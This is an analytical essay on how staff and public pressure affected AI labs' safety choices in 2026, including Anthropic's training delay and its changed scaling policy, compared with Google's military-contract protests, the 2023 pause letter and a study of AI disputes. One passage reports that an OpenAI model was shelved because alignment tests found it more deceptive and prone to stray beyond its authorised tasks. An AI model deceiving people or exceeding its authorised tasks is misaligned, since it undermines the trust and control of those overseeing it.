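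Coxon and Amodei also disagreed about what should be done. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon had also said that no private company should launch something so dangerous by itself, but Amodei's first step let Anthropic choose its own speed while evaluators watched. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that commercial competition makes the risks worse but didn't think the industry should police itself, least of all under the leadership of the company that was winning the race and about to sell shares. Trent wrote more bluntly that Anthropic's marketing department is called "existential risk".

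Paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", which was fair on 13 September but became less accurate over the autumn. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, review its internal data and interview its staff, and METR published its finding that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

### A shelved model, two calls to act and a bill

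Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

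This decision involved a real sacrifice and came less than three weeks after the thread, but the test results are enough to explain it. OpenAI had already paused part of its development after the Hugging Face attack. On 6 September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He and Jain had both signed the July letter, so the people best placed to hold back a model had reached this view before Coxon said anything. The outcry might have made it harder to release a model with poor test results, or easier to admit to holding one back, but evidence for that would have to come from OpenAI's internal discussions.

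Coxon's thread doesn't seem to have led many researchers to quit. He ended it by urging them to "call for different conditions". By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, went further than Coxon in an essay titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". Robinson and Bengio may have felt the moment was right after Coxon's thread, but each had his own reasons.

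Most of the colleagues who agreed with Coxon stayed in their jobs. In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to quit and won within days. In September 2026, several of Anthropic's senior researchers said publicly that their work might kill everyone, but none of them made staying conditional on any change. One argument for staying is that OpenAI's long-term safety team fared worse after Sutskever stopped coming to work. But an employer faces very little pressure to change when employees agree with a critic and don't threaten to leave.

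On the day Coxon posted the thread, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the administration's view: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Within two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell". That month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, according to the magazine *Reason*. Sanders was already preparing a bill when Coxon resigned, though the thread may have brought it more attention. It had not become law by early December.

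Lobbying is a better test of a company's intentions than an essay. New York legislator Alex Bores made this point in September, noting that OpenAI had been trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in several states. In October someone leaked a bill that Anthropic had drafted. Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. A month later Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and leave states free to go further in most areas. If this was a change of position, detailed criticism of the draft is more likely to have caused it than a thread that didn't mention state law.

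### The delayed training run

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. No particular incident had prompted it, he said, and Anthropic would extend it if safety work hadn't progressed enough by January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it to help develop better ones.

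Six weeks is a significant delay by the industry's standards. Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up almost half of it. And if METR is right that the company now moves twice as fast as a year ago, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then. The true loss is probably smaller, because engineers can keep improving existing models during the delay. Outsiders also have to take the company's word that it would otherwise have started in November.

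Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and the company announced the delay eleven days later, after it had collected the money from the sale. This timing makes the announcement harder to interpret, because a cynic would say that the company waited until the news could no longer hurt the sale. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other news may have moved the price, but the rise gives no sign that investors wanted to punish the company for slowing down.

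The delay came twelve weeks after Coxon's thread, and Amodei did not mention pressure from staff or the public among his reasons for it. He did describe how such pressure could work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice. A chief executive who recruits this way has good reason to worry when a researcher tells a huge audience that Anthropic is no more responsible than OpenAI. That gave Amodei a motive to respond to Coxon, but the incidents, METR's finding and his own September promises also gave him motives, and the public record doesn't show which mattered most.

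### Proposals without an agreement

Shaya Zarkesh, who had led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, left around the end of August and published his reasons on 26 November. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), which he updated after the delay became public, he gives the company "a great deal of credit" for delaying. He objects that slowing the whole industry takes "unprecedented trust and coordination between the labs", which no company can supply by publishing its own plan.

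He thinks Anthropic has a particular problem with trust because it justifies building dangerous technology by saying that its competitors would be worse. That justification weakens as its opinion of OpenAI improves, so its staff have an incentive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. Coxon had noticed something similar, and told Axios of what "sometimes feels like" excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China.

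Zarkesh saw OpenAI's publication of its pretraining losses, a few days before his letter, as "a true olive branch". The loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and companies guard the figures closely. An agreement might use them to limit the pace of AI development. But if one company's models owed their ability mostly to pretraining and another's mostly to later training by trial and error, a limit on pretraining loss would hold back only the first company, while a limit on test scores would bind both. Each could prefer the rule that suited it and sincerely defend it on safety grounds. Zarkesh expects this, and admits that loss is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do.

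Anthropic also has reasons beyond self-interest for its distrust. OpenAI's former directors had accused Altman of a lack of candour, and the company had threatened its employees' shares to keep them quiet. With outside evaluators, the companies would need to trust one another less, but Zarkesh is probably right that some judgment calls would remain. By December, OpenAI had its own pacing proposal, which *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses alongside Amodei's. The White House had also published an accord that, by Amodei's account, recommended embedded evaluators across the industry, but Anthropic still decides for itself whether to start training in January.

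## Google's military contracts, the 2023 pause letter and other protests compared

Many protests against AI companies attract wide attention but change very little, and people tend to forget them. Protests at Google can be compared unusually closely because its staff have protested against military and government contracts several times since 2018 and have clearly succeeded only once.

### Project Maven

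In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI under a programme called Project Maven. Fortune (2018) described the deal as part of a major push by Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, to sell its services to the government, a market that Amazon and Microsoft dominated.

Project Maven became public in March 2018, and more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it and to promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". They objected on grounds of conscience, but also warned that the project would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent", according to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). Digital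 Trends' *Google reportedly plans to end involvement with Project Maven* reported that about a dozen employees then resigned.

On 1 June Greene told her staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) attributes the decision to the internal protest. This seems the best explanation, since Greene had been trying to win more government work. Google also issued principles for its AI work, in which it promised to stay out of weapons and out of any surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms.

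The staff may have overestimated what their protest had won. *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (Bloomberg News, 2018) quoted an email telling the petition's signatories that Greene had promised Google "will not pursue similar DoD contracts". But The Intercept (2018) reported that the company had not ruled out other military contracts involving AI.

Google could give way without breaking an agreement because the contract was about to expire. Greene told staff that the company had "always said this was an 18-month contract". But the concession put Google's other cloud business with the Pentagon at risk.

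### Project Nimbus

In May 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contract bars the companies from denying service to particular government bodies or stopping service because of a boycott. Hundreds of workers signed letters and joined demonstrations, arguing that the technology would help a military occupation. The companies replied that the service was not for military workloads and kept the contract.

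Whether staff protest ends a contract can depend on the contract's terms. Suppose staff anger over a contract would cost a company $50 million in resignations and lost recruits, and renewing the contract would earn it $30 million. The company does better to let the contract lapse. But if the contract were still running and leaving early would cost $200 million in damages, the same level of staff anger would not be enough to make the company leave.

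Pi and colleagues say the terms made the protests ineffective, which is probably too simple. Google chose to sign those terms three years after its staff forced it out of Maven, and it has since resisted staff over a Pentagon contract not known to contain similar terms.

Protesting had also become riskier. The employees who left over Maven had resigned. In April 2024, employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Google fired 28 people, and about 20 more within days, saying that they had disrupted their colleagues' work.

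*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) includes an interview with one of them, Laura Nolan, who happens to share the reporter's surname. She said Google responded to the Maven protests by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise. She also thought layoffs had weakened the staff's position, and that companies now hoped AI might replace engineers.

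### What became of the 2018 promise

In February 2025 Google removed the pledge about weapons and surveillance from its principles. By May 2026 it had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Under the contract, Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Google can't veto particular uses, and it must adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

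None of this shows that Google has built a weapon. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that today's large models are too big and slow to run inside a drone, and that he was more worried about the precedent for later models. But Google kept the public promise its staff won in 2018 for less than seven years.

Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the Gemini deal when news of it leaked, and the total later reached about 1,000. That was about 0.5% of the workforce at Google's parent company, which had more than 180,000 employees by 2025. Nearly 5% had signed such a letter in 2018, when the company had roughly 85,000 employees. Google answered in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military.

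OpenAI had rewritten part of its own Pentagon contract over a weekend two months earlier. Google's terms appear weaker than OpenAI's, according to two outside experts Nolan consulted, yet the deal caused less of an outcry. This may be partly because Google never clearly told its staff about the deal. The DeepMind researcher said many colleagues hadn't heard of it, or of the letter against it. The public had also just been through the same argument about OpenAI.

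More publicity might not have been enough, because companies faced harsher consequences for refusing. In 2018 Google risked losing business with the Pentagon. By 2026 the government had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing similar terms, and OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted them. Reis argues that governments have little reason to restrain companies that add to national power. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that a government may also punish a company that sets its own limits.

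### The letter asking for a pause

Google's staff could take their demand to someone with the power to grant it, whereas the 2023 pause letter was addressed to every AI laboratory. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the letter in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked the laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

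The letter's critics also disagreed with one another. Sam Altman said it lacked technical detail, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. Yann LeCun opposed any pause. Researchers connected with DAIR, an institute that studies AI's present harms, complained that the letter focused on hypothetical future systems and neglected people AI was already hurting. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for far too little.

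No major laboratory paused. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July. Altman's reply also shows that compliance would have been hard to check, since a company between training runs could have claimed to be pausing without changing its plans.

The 2023 pause letter named no single decision-maker, and most of its signatories had no leverage over a company that ignored it. A company that paused alone would also have fallen behind its competitors.

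Pi and colleagues credit the letter with spurring discussion of regulation and safety audits during 2023. It probably helped, but ChatGPT had come out only four months before the letter, and politicians were going to discuss AI anyway. In May 2023 Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They had now publicly accepted much of the letter's account of the problem, but not the pause it proposed.

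In 2025, the activist Guido Reichstadter asked one company for much the same thing. He went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco for 30 days, demanding that it pause its work towards AGI until safety measures and regulation were in place. The press covered the strike, but Pi and colleagues found no report that Anthropic had responded. Few people have sacrificed more to show how serious they were, but Anthropic lost almost nothing by ignoring him.

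### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had promised to stop under certain conditions. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, six months after the pause letter. The version in force during the hunger strike, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company had safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. The policy required stronger safeguards as models became more capable.

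Anthropic replaced this policy on 24 February 2026. Pete Hegseth gave the company his ultimatum over the military use of Claude on the same day, but Anthropic (2026) doesn't mention the Pentagon when explaining the change. The table compares the two versions, using the text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Williams and Freund's analysis in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

| | Before | From February 2026 |
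|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are inadequate | Don't train or release the model | Delay only in two situations, which depend on competitors |
| Security strong enough to stop theft by hostile states | Required at a future level of capability | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Existing safeguards, such as those against help with biological weapons | Required | Still required |
| Future safety work | Stronger safeguards at each level | Public goals that are "not hard commitments" |
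| Overall assessment of risk | No regular report | A report every three to six months |

The two situations concern "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to building one. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic's safeguards fall short of theirs. The policy therefore does not require a delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is what people who worry about a race fear most.

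Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful company stopped alone, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It concedes that this had not yet happened but says it was likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

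The company also gave practical reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't prove that the risk was high. The federal government had shown little interest in safety rules, and a single company might not be able to build some of the strongest safeguards without government help.

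Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything.

Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance at the research organisation GovAI, also disliked the change at first. They thought a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act. They expected much less effect from a report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable but still defended releasing the model. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

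Williams and Freund became more favourable to the new policy on closer reading. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the old policy gave it a reason to decide that a model had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger expensive safeguards. From October 2024, a footnote also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund would rather Anthropic say honestly what it will do than make a promise it wouldn't keep.

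Critics still fault Anthropic for letting people believe that the promise was binding, which seems the most serious of the charges. For more than two years, Anthropic benefited from a reputation for having bound itself, even though a footnote allowed it to abandon the promise.

The critics did not persuade Anthropic to restore the promise. In April 2026, after readers pointed out unclear wording, Anthropic added a statement that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, which it said did not significantly change the policy's substance. Later that month it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. This partly addresses Williams and Freund's complaint that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework", though the company doesn't say that critics prompted the change. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling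 Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

If Anthropic now goes ahead with a model with inadequate safeguards, its critics will in most cases have no written commitment to cite against it.

### Forty-three disputes about AI

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* compares protests, lawsuits and complaints over many kinds of AI. Pi and colleagues gathered 87 candidate cases by searching a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest" and "lawsuit", and by drawing on two earlier studies and the news. They kept 43 in which identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, and stopped adding cases when they learned nothing new from further ones. They left out manifestos and general online discussion, which make up much of what the technologist public produces.

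The study sorts outcomes into four levels, and a case can appear at more than one: relief for the people affected, repair or withdrawal of the system, wider changes to policy or services, and little or no change. By its coding, organisations withdrew a system in 16 cases and made wider changes in 15. Six cases led to only symbolic change or none, and 16 were wholly or partly unresolved.

Of the 43 cases, 30 (70%) produced at least one real change, far above the 29% of Russian shareholder disputes in which Dyck and his co-authors found full or partial redress. But the 70% is not a success rate, because one of the earlier studies that supplied cases was about how organisations come to abandon algorithms. Unlike the list of Russian cases, it was bound to contain many successes.

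Only four of the 43 cases closely resemble the disputes over AI safety and military use: Maven, Nimbus, the pause letter and the hunger strike. Maven is the only one in which the protesters got a real change. The study codes it as both a withdrawal and a wider change, completed in 2018, but Google has since dropped the pledge that made the change wider.

The organisations usually resisted before they gave way, if they gave way at all. The table shows how many cases involved each of the study's six strategies.

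| Strategy | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Defend the system | Boris Johnson called an algorithm for grading school exams "robust" | 20 |
| Avoid scrutiny | Idaho called its formula for disability budgets a trade secret | 16 |
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada said its chatbot was a separate legal entity | 15 |
| Deny or play down the harm | Cruise left out of its first report that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian | 15 |
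| Restrict who can object, or how | The terms of Project Nimbus | 9 |
| Concede a little, or delay | Amazon appealed against a fine and carried on monitoring its workers | At least 5 |

The study found that developers responded to the pause letter and the hunger strike only symbolically or not at all. They did not need a strategy because ignoring these protests did them little harm.

Four disputes ended quickly because the harm was immediate, people could see who had caused it, and the organisation had an easy alternative. In August 2020, for instance, the British exam algorithm marked down nearly 40% of A-level grades. After days of protest, the government went back to teachers' assessed grades.

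The Nimbus campaign and the pause letter had publicity and broad support, but both mostly concerned feared future harm. The Nimbus campaign threatened a binding contract, and the pause letter threatened the whole industry's direction. Pi and colleagues conclude that a strong coalition can't make up for the lack of an enforceable rule or a workable alternative. They chose their cases for variety, so they can't say how often this holds. Maven partly fits the pattern, because the harm there was also mostly in the future, but Google could easily leave the project.

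They suggest that campaigns about future harm should gather evidence and win procedural safeguards before demanding that anyone withdraw a system. An organisation may also fail to carry out what it has agreed to. In 2017 Idaho settled a lawsuit over its budget formula by agreeing to replace the formula. In March 2025 a court found the state's health department in contempt because it still had not done so.
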